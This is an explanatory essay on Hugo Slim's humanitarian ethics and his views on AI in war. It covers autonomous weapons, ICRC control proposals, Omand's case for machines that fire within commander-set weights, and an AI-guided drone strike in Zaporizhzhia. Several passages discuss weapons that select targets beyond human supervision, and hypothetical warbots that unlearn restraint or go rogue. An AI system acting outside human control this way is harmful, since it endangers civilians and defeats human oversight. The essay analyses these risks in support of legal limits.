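# Hugo Slim on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War

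## Who is Hugo Slim, and what ethics does he bring to war and technology?

Hugo Slim (born 1961) is a British scholar of the ethics of war and humanitarian aid. He led policy work at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of the laws of war, for five years until 2020, and now directs a research institute at the University of Oxford. Artificial intelligence is a modest part of his work, covered in one book, *Solferino 21* (2022), about how war and aid are changing in this century, and in a few essays, speeches and interviews. By 2022 he had spent more than thirty years studying what people at war owe to those who are not fighting.

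### From theology to the Red Cross

Slim earned a theology degree at Oxford and then worked in aid. According to the author's note in Slim (2005), he worked for Save the Children UK and the United Nations between 1983 and 1994, in Morocco, Sudan, Ethiopia and the Palestinian territories. He taught on a master's course in development and humanitarian practice at Oxford Brookes University from 1994 to 2003, then spent four years at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva body that mediates in armed conflicts. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Hugo Slim*, he led research on humanitarian ethics at Oxford from 2012 to 2015, the year he joined the ICRC. He returned to Oxford after leaving the ICRC.

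Slim is director of the Las Casas Institute for Social Justice at Blackfriars Hall, Oxford, according to the hall's current staff page, *Dr Hugo Slim*, and the publisher's note on the 2024 edition of his *Solferino 21*. The hall's earlier announcement, *Hugo Slim to join the Las Casas Institute for Social Justice* (2021), called him a senior research fellow, a title the staff page also lists. He holds a second senior research fellowship elsewhere in Oxford, which probably explains some of the variation in how sources describe him.

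Slim's theological background shows in his work. He looks to scripture for evidence of how people have limited war, and he used Jesus as his test case when he spoke to Catholic aid workers about neutrality. His years in the field show mostly in his impatience with people who think aid can avoid moral compromise.

### The ICRC and the rules of war

In 1859 a Swiss businessman, Henry Dunant, came upon the battlefield of Solferino in northern Italy and found that nobody was protecting the wounded. The movement he started produced the ICRC and the Geneva Conventions, the treaties at the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Slim, then on the ICRC's staff, described its work in the Carnegie Council interview *Humanitarian Ethics and the Red Cross, with Hugo Slim* (2017). The ICRC visits prisoners, looks for missing people, keeps water and health services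 going, and presses governments and armed groups to obey the law. It had about 15,000 staff at the time, most of them working in conflicts in their own countries.

Four humanitarian principles guide that work. The Red Cross and Red Crescent proclaimed them in 1965 as part of a list of seven, and the UN General Assembly adopted these four in 1991 and 2004, as Kapila recounts in *Our ancient humanitarian principles need an upgrade*. Humanity means that aid's only goals are to protect life and health and to secure respect for the human being. Impartiality means that need alone decides who gets help. Neutrality means taking no side, so that every side will let the aid through. Independence means that an agency makes its own decisions, which for the ICRC depends on practical things like owning its trucks and planes.

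Those principles govern aid. Three rules of IHL govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage expected. Precaution obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to take feasible steps to spare civilians. (Slim's own list in 2017 had humanity, distinction and proportionality on it, and left precaution out.)

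Slim explained proportionality to the interviewer as fighting in proportion to the threat. His example of a breach was an army that sends in jets and blows up a whole street because fighters are shooting from a couple of windows in one city house. The legal rule is a little different, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so an army may use far more force than its enemy does if no civilians are in the way.

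His street example illustrates all three rules. Distinction lets the army attack the gunmen, and the house while they fire from it, but not the homes on either side, so attacking the whole street is unlawful. Dropping a large bomb on the house would be aimed at a lawful target, but if the commander expects the blast to kill three families next door, proportionality would almost certainly forbid it, because that harm is so great compared with the gain of stopping two riflemen. Precaution requires the commander to find out who else is in the building before attacking, choose the weapon and the moment likely to hurt the fewest civilians, warn the residents if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the house is full of children.

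### Why people kill civilians

Slim's first major book on war, *Killing Civilians* (2007), starts from the fact that people break these rules all the time and usually have reasons. In *A greater understanding of why civilians are targeted in conflict is vital*, Slim (2007) describes watching a football match in northern Uganda beside a former spokesman of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for murdering and mutilating villagers. After a bad tackle, the man leapt from his chair and shouted for the player to be sent off. When Slim asked him afterwards why his group killed civilians, he grew angry, asked what a civilian was, and told Slim to go around the area for a bit and then come and tell him.

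Slim wrote that humanitarians chant from the touchline about innocent civilians without knowing what people inside a war make of the idea. He arranged those people's attitudes on a spectrum. Some reject the idea and see every enemy as a threat to destroy; his example is Hitler. Others accept it but make an exception because they think their cause matters too much, and he put both Churchill and Hamas in this group. A third group finds civilian identity too ambiguous to respect, since the farmer and the policeman's girlfriend are also somehow involved in the war. Others kill civilians for revenge. Some forces try not to kill civilians and regret it when they do, which is how American, British and Israeli forces seemed to him to think in 2007.

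The book also describes "seven spheres" of civilian suffering, which Biedermann lists in *Book Review*, a notice for an Australian army readership. They include killing, injury and rape, forced movement, impoverishment, famine, disease and distress, and much of this happens far from any shooting. Biedermann also highlights Slim's view that repeating that such acts are illegal changes few minds, so one should appeal to fighters' self-interest, their sense of fairness, and even mercy and honour.

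Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, reviewed Slim beside the political scientist Alexander Downes, who had built a data set of interstate wars from 1816 to 2003. Downes found that states kill civilians because they are desperate to win a long war and save lives on their own side, or because they want to take territory. Democracies do it as readily as dictatorships. Downes argues that hatred of the enemy grows as the war gets worse, whereas Slim thinks that ideas about the enemy help to start the brutality. Slim chose his cases, in his own words, with "no particular rationale", so Downes has better evidence about the causes. If ideology is partly an excuse that desperate armies use, arguing against it will save fewer people than Slim hopes. However, Slim's category of exception already comes close to what Downes means by desperation.

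Downes's numbers do not affect Slim's moral claim. Slim places the civilian at the moral centre of war because of a "timeless moral sense", as Kinsella quotes him, that not all enemies are to be treated alike. He told the Carnegie Council that humanity in war is "a global ethic", and cited the Bible, the Quran and Eastern scriptures, all of which set limits to violence. These texts are decent evidence that the idea is old and widespread, but weaker evidence that the traditions agree on whom to spare. Slim himself called it a tragedy that people recognise these norms and then abandon them in the heat of war. Kinsella went further, finding "we are all the same" too flimsy a foundation for protecting civilians, since so many of the killers Slim himself describes do not believe it.

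### Aid as a series of hard choices

*Humanitarian Ethics* (2015) is about aid workers rather than fighters. According to the summary by its publisher, Hurst, Slim considers when working with an abusive regime becomes complicity, whether an agency should run services in a camp that is really a place of internment, and whether aid workers encourage ethnic cleansing by always being ready to clean up after it. He had been writing about such questions since at least 1997, when he complained that aid workers used the word "dilemma" for choices that were merely difficult.

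An aid worker once asked Slim whether "humanitarian ethics" was a contradiction in terms. In Global Geneva's *Navigating Ethical Humanitarian Aid Practices Today* (2017), he replied that aid is messy and open to manipulation, but that this may only make it difficult, not unethical. He wanted an "ethics of struggle", in which people do what is possible and best in terrible circumstances, and start again in the next war. He does not expect calculation to settle such cases. Following the philosopher David Hume, he told the Carnegie Council that emotion is often the first moral prompt, and that we then have to use reason to work out what the feeling means.

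In the same interview he faced the charge that aid creates a moral hazard, because an army may drive people out more readily if it knows that someone will feed them. Slim agreed that this happens, but he denied that it was the aid workers' moral problem and held the people who decide to break the law responsible. He places the blame fairly, but an agency that can foresee the effect still has to decide what to do about it. The review article *Dictates of Conscience in the Humanitarian System* makes a related point about the book as a whole. It treats Slim's ethics as an ethics for individuals, whose actions become part of a wider web of causes and effects that they often cannot assess.

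Slim has moved furthest from the ICRC, his old employer, on neutrality. In 2017 he said that his job required him to prove himself "absolutely neutral", but after leaving he argued that a good humanitarian need not be neutral. Slim (2021) wrote *Humanitarian resistance and military dictatorship* some ten weeks after the army seized power in Myanmar. He thought Western agencies could deal with the junta on neutral terms and save whomever it let them reach, or side with the democratic movement and work secretly through its networks, as some aid workers had done in El Salvador in the 1980s. He admitted that the second course meant huge risks and uncertain results, and he allowed that an agency might honourably choose neither.

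He later defended the position on legal and moral grounds. In *Humanitarian resistance*, a 2022 Humanitarian Practice Network paper, he argued that neither human rights law nor international humanitarian law requires relief to be neutral. On this view, even people who support an unjust cause can do humanitarian work if they hold to humanity and impartiality and are not complicit in deliberate inhumanity. By 2023 he was calling neutrality more often a vice than a virtue. In *Is it ethical to be neutral*, he argues that those who choose neutrality must show that it is right in their situation, that their goal is important enough to justify it, and that the warring parties are not exploiting it for wicked ends.

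The best reply comes from Terry (2022), who once agreed with him. In *Taking action not sides*, she recalls arguing two decades earlier that Médecins Sans Frontières should drop neutrality from its charter because it put oppressors and victims on an equal footing. She changed her mind after working for the ICRC in Myanmar and spending two years studying its practice in Sudan and Afghanistan. She now sees neutrality as an "operational posture" for getting to people. During the genocide in Rwanda, the head of the ICRC's team, Philippe Gaillard, took an ambulance out every day to look for survivors. At each roadblock he got out, sat down with the killers and talked politely, and sometimes they let him pass.

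Slim and Terry disagree less than this suggests, because both treat neutrality as a means. Slim grants that it gives aid workers access in some places, and a declared partisan probably could not have brought that ambulance through. But a neutral agency in Myanmar needs the junta's consent to reach people whom the opposition's networks can reach without it. Slim and Terry still disagree about whether both kinds of relief can be called "humanitarian" without harm. A militiaman who hears that humanitarians sometimes take sides has less reason to trust the next ambulance. Slim acknowledges this risk but still wants partisan relief recognised.

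### Hybrid humanity

Slim thinks about machines in much the same way, by asking what end they serve. His fullest general statement on technology is "The Power of Humanity", an essay published on the ICRC's blog in July 2019. He distinguishes humanity as a species, as humane behaviour and as a single global identity, and discusses technology under the first. A lion or a microbe could easily beat an unaided human being, he argues, but people use spears, guns, horses, cars and vaccines. He writes that people have always been "part human and part technology", in a mix that keeps changing, and gives the example of himself typing on a laptop while an electric fan keeps him cool.

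Slim thinks people have been hybrids with their technology since the spear, and that AI, robotics and biotechnology extend this condition by a giant leap. He expects interfaces between people and machines to move into bodies and minds. He thinks some of today's grandchildren will probably live forever, and talk and listen in a hundred places at once as holograms or humanoid drones. These forecasts are loose, and he offers no mechanism for most of them. The continuity he describes is more useful. If people have long been hybrids, then AI raises a question they have faced before, which is whether they will be wise enough to use much more power humanely.

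Slim's essay lists the risk that human inventions "help and harm" among the permanent problems of the species, which is the closest it comes to saying that a technology's moral value depends on its use. He was more direct in *Dr. Hugo Slim on the Changing Landscape of Humanitarian Action*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs in February 2020. If armies can use digital and robotic technology to military advantage, he said, aid agencies can use it to humanitarian advantage. Drones can survey ground full of unexploded bombs before a clearance team walks in, and people had already used them to move urgent blood supplies. He also thought phones and social media could bring aid workers closer to people through a real if distant "digital proximity".

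In all of these examples, a person decides what the device is for. The 2019 essay also discusses machines that Slim expects to develop "new levels of autonomy", which machine learning will carry beyond what their makers created. He thinks these machines may one day have consciousness, feelings and rights. He therefore wants to extend the principle of humanity, which he criticises for being concerned with only one species, to animals and perhaps machines. He also wants agreement on how machines can themselves "behave with humanity", especially as weapons. When a reader queried his phrase "non-human machine", which looks redundant, Slim answered that he had been trying to say "human-like (but not human) machine", and that he still found it all quite complicated.

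Autonomous weapons complicate the answer "It depends on use", which works for a spear because the person who throws it has chosen the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A commander still decides to switch it on, and that decision can be judged like any other use of a weapon. But the machine now chooses between the gunman at the window and the family next door, and that choice matters most under the rules of war. Slim later called such a machine a "non-human combatant". Perhaps the commander can be held morally responsible for everything that follows from the decision to activate it. If not, some of the judgment has passed to a machine that nobody is using in the ordinary sense.

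## When does an AI weapon stop being a weapon?

Slim put this question to several audiences in 2019, the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. In July, the Malaysian Institute of Defence and Security, MiDAS (2019), invited him to Kuala Lumpur to talk about AI and cyberwarfare. On 12 November, the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani published his article on the same subject, probably based on the talk. The first half of the article contains his argument about weapons, and the second half is about cyber attacks.

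### The sword that fights alone

Slim starts with the example of a sword. A smith makes it, but it has no mind of its own, and it lies on the grass while the warrior rests. It becomes a weapon only when someone picks it up. Slim concludes that a weapon, in the traditional sense, works only under human control, so a sword that leapt up and fought alone would no longer be a weapon. He would call it a "non-human combatant".

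He then replaces the sword with an AI system that an army sends onto a battlefield to loiter, patrol or look for the enemy. People have programmed it within certain limits, but it learns as it goes and makes its own decisions about targets. Slim asks when such a system stops being a weapon and becomes a combatant. He leaves the question open and calls it the challenge of autonomy.

Slim also raises the problem of humanitarian judgement. Programmers might build distinction, precaution and proportionality into the system at the start, but it would keep learning from the war around it. He asks whether it would become more or less humane, and whether anyone could predict which. His last problem is speed. A person may be formally in charge but unable to follow a machine that learns and decides far faster than a person can think. He notes that a text message from Kuala Lumpur reaches Jakarta almost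 at once, and doubts that anyone could control machines working at that pace over a complex battlefield.

It helps to treat autonomy, judgement and speed separately because they call for different remedies. An army could remove much of the worry about judgement by stopping its machines from learning after launch, and it could address speed by slowing them down. The machines would still pick their own targets, so the concern about autonomy would remain.

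Slim had put the idea more boldly that May. In *Practising humanity in changing conflict* (2019), he asked an audience in Canberra whether AI would remain a weapon in the strict sense or become a non-human combatant with "ethical expertise and responsibility of its own". In November he wrote only of autonomy and decisions, not responsibility. The local press account, The Strategist's *New wars, new weapons* (2019), opened with his warning of an arms race in such machines. He was firm that the law would stay the same, and that states must design any new weapon so that it can comply with IHL and armies must then use it lawfully.

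In the same speech he said that commanders rely much more on judgement than on formulas, and that virtue and character best produce that judgement. If he is right, building restraint into a machine as a default will achieve little, because programmers can supply formulas but not character.

### Landmines and the law

Slim recognizes that landmines are an awkward exception to his definition. A landmine kills without anyone operating it, sometimes years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. Slim writes that landmines and covered pits are "really traps set by humans", which tend to strike indiscriminately, and then returns to the sword. He dismisses the exception too quickly. Armies and treaties treat mines as weapons, and a mine resembles a loitering drone more closely than a sword does, because the person who sets it leaves without knowing who will come along.

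Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe the problem with autonomous weapons in almost exactly that way in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report from a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The environment triggers the weapon, they write, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, the time or the place of the strike. They also draw on the debate on mines to decide when an attack begins. In a 1982 survey, members of an international society of military lawyers generally felt that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers someone. Boulanin and colleagues reason similarly that an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when someone activates it, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not found them yet. The ICRC (2025) also gave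 anti-personnel mines a separate part in a position paper on autonomous weapons.

If activation is the attack, the person who activates the machine is the attacker, and explaining who did what does not require a non-human combatant. But unlike a mine, whose trigger stays as the factory made it, a system that keeps learning after launch may change what it treats as a target, so the person who activated it cannot know what it will attack. Boulanin and colleagues note that such weapons have been called "unpredictable by design".

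Slim's question therefore depends more on the words "learning as it goes" than on the sword. Without those words, it would cover machines that hardly anyone would call combatants, such as air-defence systems with autonomous modes. According to the ICRC's June 2019 policy paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, these systems already select and attack targets, generally using simple software that follows fixed rules.

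The word "combatant" is also a problem, because in the law of war a combatant is a person who may lawfully kill enemy fighters, must obey the rules while doing so, and can be tried for breaking them. The ICRC insisted in the same paper that the rules address humans, that humans answer for violations, and that a fighter's responsibility "cannot be transferred to a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm". Only weeks earlier, in Canberra, its head of policy had asked whether a machine might come to hold responsibility.

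Slim can be read charitably, since he was asking what armies might one day build, while the ICRC was stating what the law requires. But his phrase could still do harm. The ICRC warned of a "moral buffer", the risk that people shift their responsibility onto the system, and describing that system as a combatant that is not human could give commanders an excuse to do so. The phrase is vivid and useful as a warning about machines that nobody controls, but lawyers should not use it.

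### Human control in practice

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. During Slim's five years as head of policy, the ICRC's main concern in those talks was autonomy in what it calls the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and it worried less about drones that steer themselves. It did not oppose new military technology as such, since more precise weapons may spare civilians. It pressed states to decide how closely people must supervise a weapon while it operates, how predictable and reliable the weapon must be, and what limits to put on its targets, its surroundings, and the time and space in which it operates.

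In its 2019 paper, the ICRC extended this policy to AI in general and addressed all three of Slim's problems, often more concretely than he did. On judgement, it explained that machine-learning systems build their own rules from data, that developers find it hard to tell what a system has learned, and that the same system may respond differently to the same situation. Learning after deployment makes all of this worse. On speed, it suggested that armies may have to design systems that inform decisions at "human speed". It also warned that a person in the loop may not be enough, because that person may not know what the system is doing, have too little time to step in, or trust the system too much.

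The ICRC applied the same reasoning to software that only advises. A program that recommends targets can help a commander identify civilians as well as enemies, but it can also lead him to make worse decisions faster. If its output launches an attack directly, the ICRC regards it as an autonomous weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues describe in more detail what can go wrong. Proportionality compares harm with military advantage, which have no common unit, whereas the weapon works from sensor readings and a stored target profile. Circumstances also change. The house in Slim's street example stops being a lawful target once the gunmen have left and the army has no further military reason to destroy it, but a target profile programmed the day before will not reflect that.

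They recommend combining three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets and tasks, how long and how far it operates, and the effects it can have, and they include a way to switch it off.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example by using it only where no civilians are present.
- Controls through human–machine interaction allow someone to supervise the weapon and intervene.

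In Slim's street, an army might confine a machine to one block for ten minutes and keep an operator ready to recall it. But the environmental control would probably rule out using it there at all, because families live on both sides of the gunmen. These measures also partly address the problem of speed, because people can set the targets, area and time limit before launch, when they don't have to keep pace with the machine. However, the army gives up much of the flexibility that made the weapon attractive.

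Slim should not get the credit for these texts. The ICRC issued the 2019 paper in its own name. His November article repeats its definition of AI almost word for word, so he clearly knew the paper, but how much he contributed to it is unknown. The SIPRI report expresses the views of its four authors. Slim is not one of them, nor is he one of the workshop participants and reviewers they thank. He explained the policy in public, and the sword and the combatant were his own additions. He ended the Astro Awani article by announcing a second one, in which he would recommend law and human control as the best guides and offer some optimism.

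### Could a machine obey the law better?

There is a respectable case that Slim and the ICRC worry about the wrong thing. The simplest argument is that an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit, while a weapon that can recognise what is in front of it might at least turn away from a bus. For this reason, some experts think armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons.

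David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, now supports a more ambitious version. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, that recent advances in AI have changed his mind. A soldier deciding whether to fire has to ask whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how many civilians may die, and whether there is another way. Omand sees these questions as weighted trade-offs. Commanders could set the weights in advance, and engineers could train a system to apply them and log what it did.

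He does not think this would make the machine a moral agent. The commander who set the weights would be responsible for its mistakes, and the log would make the machine's decision easier to trace than one a frightened person made in three seconds under fire. Omand agrees with Slim that speed is a problem but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that there may be no time for a human decision against a swarm of drones or a hypersonic missile, so people should set the limits, supervise, and let the machine act.

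The ICRC replied to hopes of this kind in an advocacy paper of June 2026, arguing that civilians in the most technologically sophisticated wars of recent years had suffered "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and had not been better off. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), from the same month, makes the broader claim that AI and other new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians. This is good evidence that accurate tools do not make an army restrained, but much weaker evidence about Omand's proposal, because it does not compare a trained machine with a soldier under the same orders.

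Boulanin and colleagues record a better objection from their workshop. Some experts held that the law requires a person's judgement about the particular attack, however capable the machine becomes. Others thought, like Omand, that technology might one day overcome the legal difficulties. But when a commander sets the weights in the morning, they cannot include the judgement he would have made on seeing the street that afternoon. Omand might answer that rules of engagement also fix judgements in advance, and he does want the weights to adapt to context. But a soldier applying rules of engagement can still judge the situation and refuse.

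However, if the system mistakes the family next door for fighters, its log will show no expected civilian deaths and no problem with the weights it used. Investigators would then need to know why the system made the mistake, but the ICRC warned in its 2019 paper that many machine-learning systems cannot explain their outputs to users.

Omand is most persuasive about the sea, where he imagines a warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to stop a swarm of drones. Few civilians are likely to be near the drones, and an ICRC expert stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that the organization does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, so the hard disagreement is about cities.

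### A drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the investigation for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The Ukrainian officials and drone experts he interviewed said people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick its exact target there by itself. It was most likely looking for propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise.

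The investigators believed this partly because the drones recovered in the city had no antennas through which a pilot could steer them. The drones carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said the computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and code. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from the newspaper's photographs, but those photographs showed two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report by an independent Russian outlet, points out that the report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. For that drone, readers depend on the word of officials from a country at war with Russia, though the pattern across the recovered drones makes their account credible.

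Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. A machine may have chosen whom to kill even earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report from that June, in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier. They had instructions to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

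The Zaporizhzhia strike fits Slim's problem of autonomy only in part. People chose the petrol station, and the drone selected a target there. One Ukrainian expert described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool", trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. It is more independent than a sword but far from being a combatant, and the search for the attacker should begin with the people who launched it.

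Slim's fear about judgement was that a machine might unlearn restraint. Nobody has reported that this drone learned anything in flight. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at recruitment centres. If they are right, the inhumanity was in the orders, and Slim's earlier work on why people kill civilians explains the strike better than his worry about machine learning. The strike also counts against Omand's proposal, which depends on a commander who wants an ethical machine, because a commander who does not care about civilians can set the weight the machine gives them to zero.

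Slim imagined a supervisor who cannot keep up, but as far as anyone can tell, the drone in Zaporizhzhia had no supervisor once it was in the air. It had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off, however quickly they thought. Armies have a strong reason to build drones this way, because drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine and a drone like this does not need one.

### The search for binding rules

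In 2021, the year after Slim left, the ICRC called on states to adopt legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) restated in March that it wants a new treaty to ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target human beings directly. The treaty would restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require that people can supervise them and switch them off in time. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting the permitted weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as a tank, which would exclude a house that gunmen are using.

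The Zaporizhzhia drone would have broken several of these restrictions, since it flew to a petrol station in a city and nobody could recall it. But the ban on targeting people might not have covered it, because its makers had apparently trained it to look for tanks of gas. Three people died, which is a good reason not to settle for the two bans alone.

ICRC president Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres first appealed jointly for a treaty in October 2023 (Spoljaric, 2025, *Preserving human control over the use of force*). They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). If the story from Bakhmut is true, machines had already done so. In October the ICRC published *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026)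 on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, and the title could serve as a summary of its policy.

In Canberra in 2019, Slim complained of a "negotiations freeze" and blamed it on states that wanted to get ahead in the arms race before negotiating. By the time the CCW's review conference met in November 2026, Russia and Ukraine had both tested drones that select their own targets. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) expressed regret that states at the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Four days later, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the fighting beyond human control.

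## What does "Solferino 21" say about AI and the return of big war?

Slim's fullest account of AI in war is in the first part of *Solferino 21*, as part of a larger forecast about how great powers will fight. The title refers to the battle that Henry Dunant came upon in June 1859. A French and Sardinian army fought the Austrians near Solferino for 14 hours along a 40-kilometre front, with about 300,000 troops in the field. Dunant spent five days nursing the wounded in a church in a nearby town, and in 1862 he published *A Memory of Solferino*, a short book about the battle. According to ELAC's *Dunant’s original humanitarian vision*, a page from the Oxford institute that hosted Slim's project, Dunant proposed volunteer societies in every country to care for the wounded, an international society to support them, and a treaty to protect the wounded. By 1864 the new movement existed and states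 had agreed the First Geneva Convention.

Slim set out to take stock again 160 years later, and the "21" in his title stands for the 21st century. He led the project with two researchers, Nicholas Barker and Moshe Ben Hamo Yeger, and the ICRC and the Red Cross societies of Germany, Norway and Britain paid for it. Luis Felipe Piedrahíta-Ramírez, who teaches philosophy in Colombia, notes in his review that Slim had meant to assess aid work on the ground, but the pandemic got in the way.

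The book has three parts, on warfare, civilians and the humanitarian system. Slim (2022) drew three calls to action from it in a post on the ICRC's blog on 10 February 2022:

- Prepare for big wars, and give priority to the ethics and law of AI-based weapons.
- Support what civilians do to keep themselves alive, and include men and boys as well as women and girls.
- Invest much more in national aid networks and in simpler aid.

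The first prediction is that great powers may soon fight each other again and that AI will be used throughout the fighting. These are separate claims, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

### From industrial war to computerised war

Slim compares 2022 with 1862, the year Dunant's book was published. In the decades after the book, armies acquired automatic guns, poison gas and bombers. At Omdurman in 1898, Slim writes, British forces killed 12,000 Sudanese troops in one morning and lost 47 of their own. He thinks war has reached a similar change, from industrial to computerised weapons, and calls it a new "Solferino moment".

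ELAC's *Warfare today and tomorrow*, a summary of this part of the book, lists ten traits of the wars fought between 2000 and 2021. Most were small in military terms, many were long, and more of the fighting took place in cities. Slim thinks only computerised warfare is really new. Armies now fight with "systems of systems", whose speed and precision are well beyond the individual operator's understanding. Commanders get real-time advice from surveillance software, and drones fly alone, in swarms or close beside soldiers.

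In a big war, great powers would use these systems directly against each other. Slim told Foulkes (2022), in *What can a 19th century battle teach us about war and humanitarianism?*, that the risk lay between China, Russia, Europe, the United States and India. He expects them to fight on land, at sea, in the air and in three new domains. The first is outer space, which is already the "back office" of war on the ground and where he thinks conflict is likely within ten years. The second is cyberspace, where people attack and defend computer systems. The third is personal information space, made up of phones and other connected devices through which an enemy can reach people individually.

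Slim took a while to settle on the list. In 2020 he told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that he planned to write about "battle spaces", including climate space, urban space and social space. The sixth domain is still loosely defined. In the blog post it covers people's information and devices, while the ELAC summary adds soldiers' bodies, implants, stamina drugs and exoskeletons. It also overlaps with cyberspace, since hacking a phone means attacking a computer. The idea is more useful for warning civilians than for predicting where armies will fight.

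Slim's comparison of Solferino with recent battles is weaker than he makes it, because the difference in deaths may be much smaller than he thinks. He writes that Solferino killed over 30,000 soldiers and wounded tens of thousands more. Foulkes counts almost 40,000 dead, wounded and missing altogether, which is less than Slim's figures add up to. Slim has probably counted most of the wounded as dead. Solferino still involved far more troops than Mosul, the largest recent battle he cites, where 94,000 Iraqi troops faced 12,000 fighters.

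Boyd van Dijk, a historian of the Geneva Conventions, makes a broader criticism in Just Security's *A Memory of Solferino*. He thinks it "highly unlikely" that the battle was a tipping point in European history, and he wonders whether Slim draws the right lessons from it. Slim himself says the machine guns came after the battle. Slim may still be right about AI, but he has to show it with evidence from today's weapons, because the analogy with Solferino doesn't prove it.

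### Tools and agents

Slim draws his account of the change in weapons from Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London and author of *I, Warbot* (2021). He takes from Payne the contrast between earlier weapons, which "were tools", and AI, which "is an agent". Slim had already described, in 2019, a sword that fights alone, so Payne gave him better words for the idea, and probably the word "warbot" too.

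A chess program is an agent in the weak sense that it chooses its own moves, but nobody blames it for losing. Slim sometimes claims more for AI. According to the ELAC summary, AI weapons "may even be achieving" a "functional moral autonomy" in which they make ethical decisions on their own. The summary includes no example. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia four years later had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, which falls far short of making ethical decisions.

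Payne is also more doubtful than Slim about what law can do. He thinks autonomous weapons are "too useful for states to outlaw", according to the publisher Hurst's page for his book *I, Warbot*. A reader quoted there says Payne thinks a ban might backfire and offers three rules for using the weapons instead. Slim puts his hopes in ethics and law, and in the ICRC's efforts to persuade states to accept limits. Payne's pessimism has held up well so far. States decided against pursuing a treaty in December 2021, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

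Slim's ethical worries about warbots concern judgement, responsibility and what he calls human authenticity. He asks how anyone can be sure that programmers have taught the machine to follow the laws of war, and who is responsible if it goes rogue. He suggests a "hybrid liability" that would recognise some non-human responsibility alongside human responsibility. Authenticity is the vaguest of these concerns. He fears that war and suffering will lose some of their significance if people no longer do the killing directly. But gunners and bomber crews have killed people they never saw for more than a century, and their victims suffered no less. War may well matter less, though, to a country that sends only machines and loses none of its own people.

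### The school or the supermarket

Slim's main example appears in *A Great Overview of the past, present and future of War*, a review by Oxfam adviser Duncan Green (2022). In it, enemy fire hits a largely autonomous warbot, which begins to lose control and must crash into either a school or a busy supermarket. Slim asks what happens when such a machine has to make that judgement.

Suppose first that the warbot is an ordinary aircraft whose pilot has a few seconds to choose and may not know whether it is a school day. She might choose the school because its playground looks empty, or the supermarket because she has children, or turn away from whichever building she saw first. The rule of distinction hardly helps her, because it governs attacks and she is not trying to attack anyone. Most people would forgive her either way, unless she steered at the children to save herself. They would see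 someone doing her best in a terrible moment, which is roughly how Slim sees aid workers.

An engineer who writes the rule beforehand has no such excuse, because he has time to think, and his choice governs every machine of that model. He also has to put numbers on things that the pilot can leave vague. Suppose the school holds 200 people when it is open, the system estimates a one in five chance that it is open, and the supermarket certainly holds 60 people. The expected number of people is then 40 at the school and 60 at the supermarket, so a rule that minimises this number sends the machine into the school. If the rule counts each child as two adults, and nearly everyone at the school is a child, the school's score rises to about 80 and the machine hits the supermarket. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the army has to defend it to the families afterwards. An enemy who found out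 that warbots avoid schools would also have a reason to put his guns beside them.

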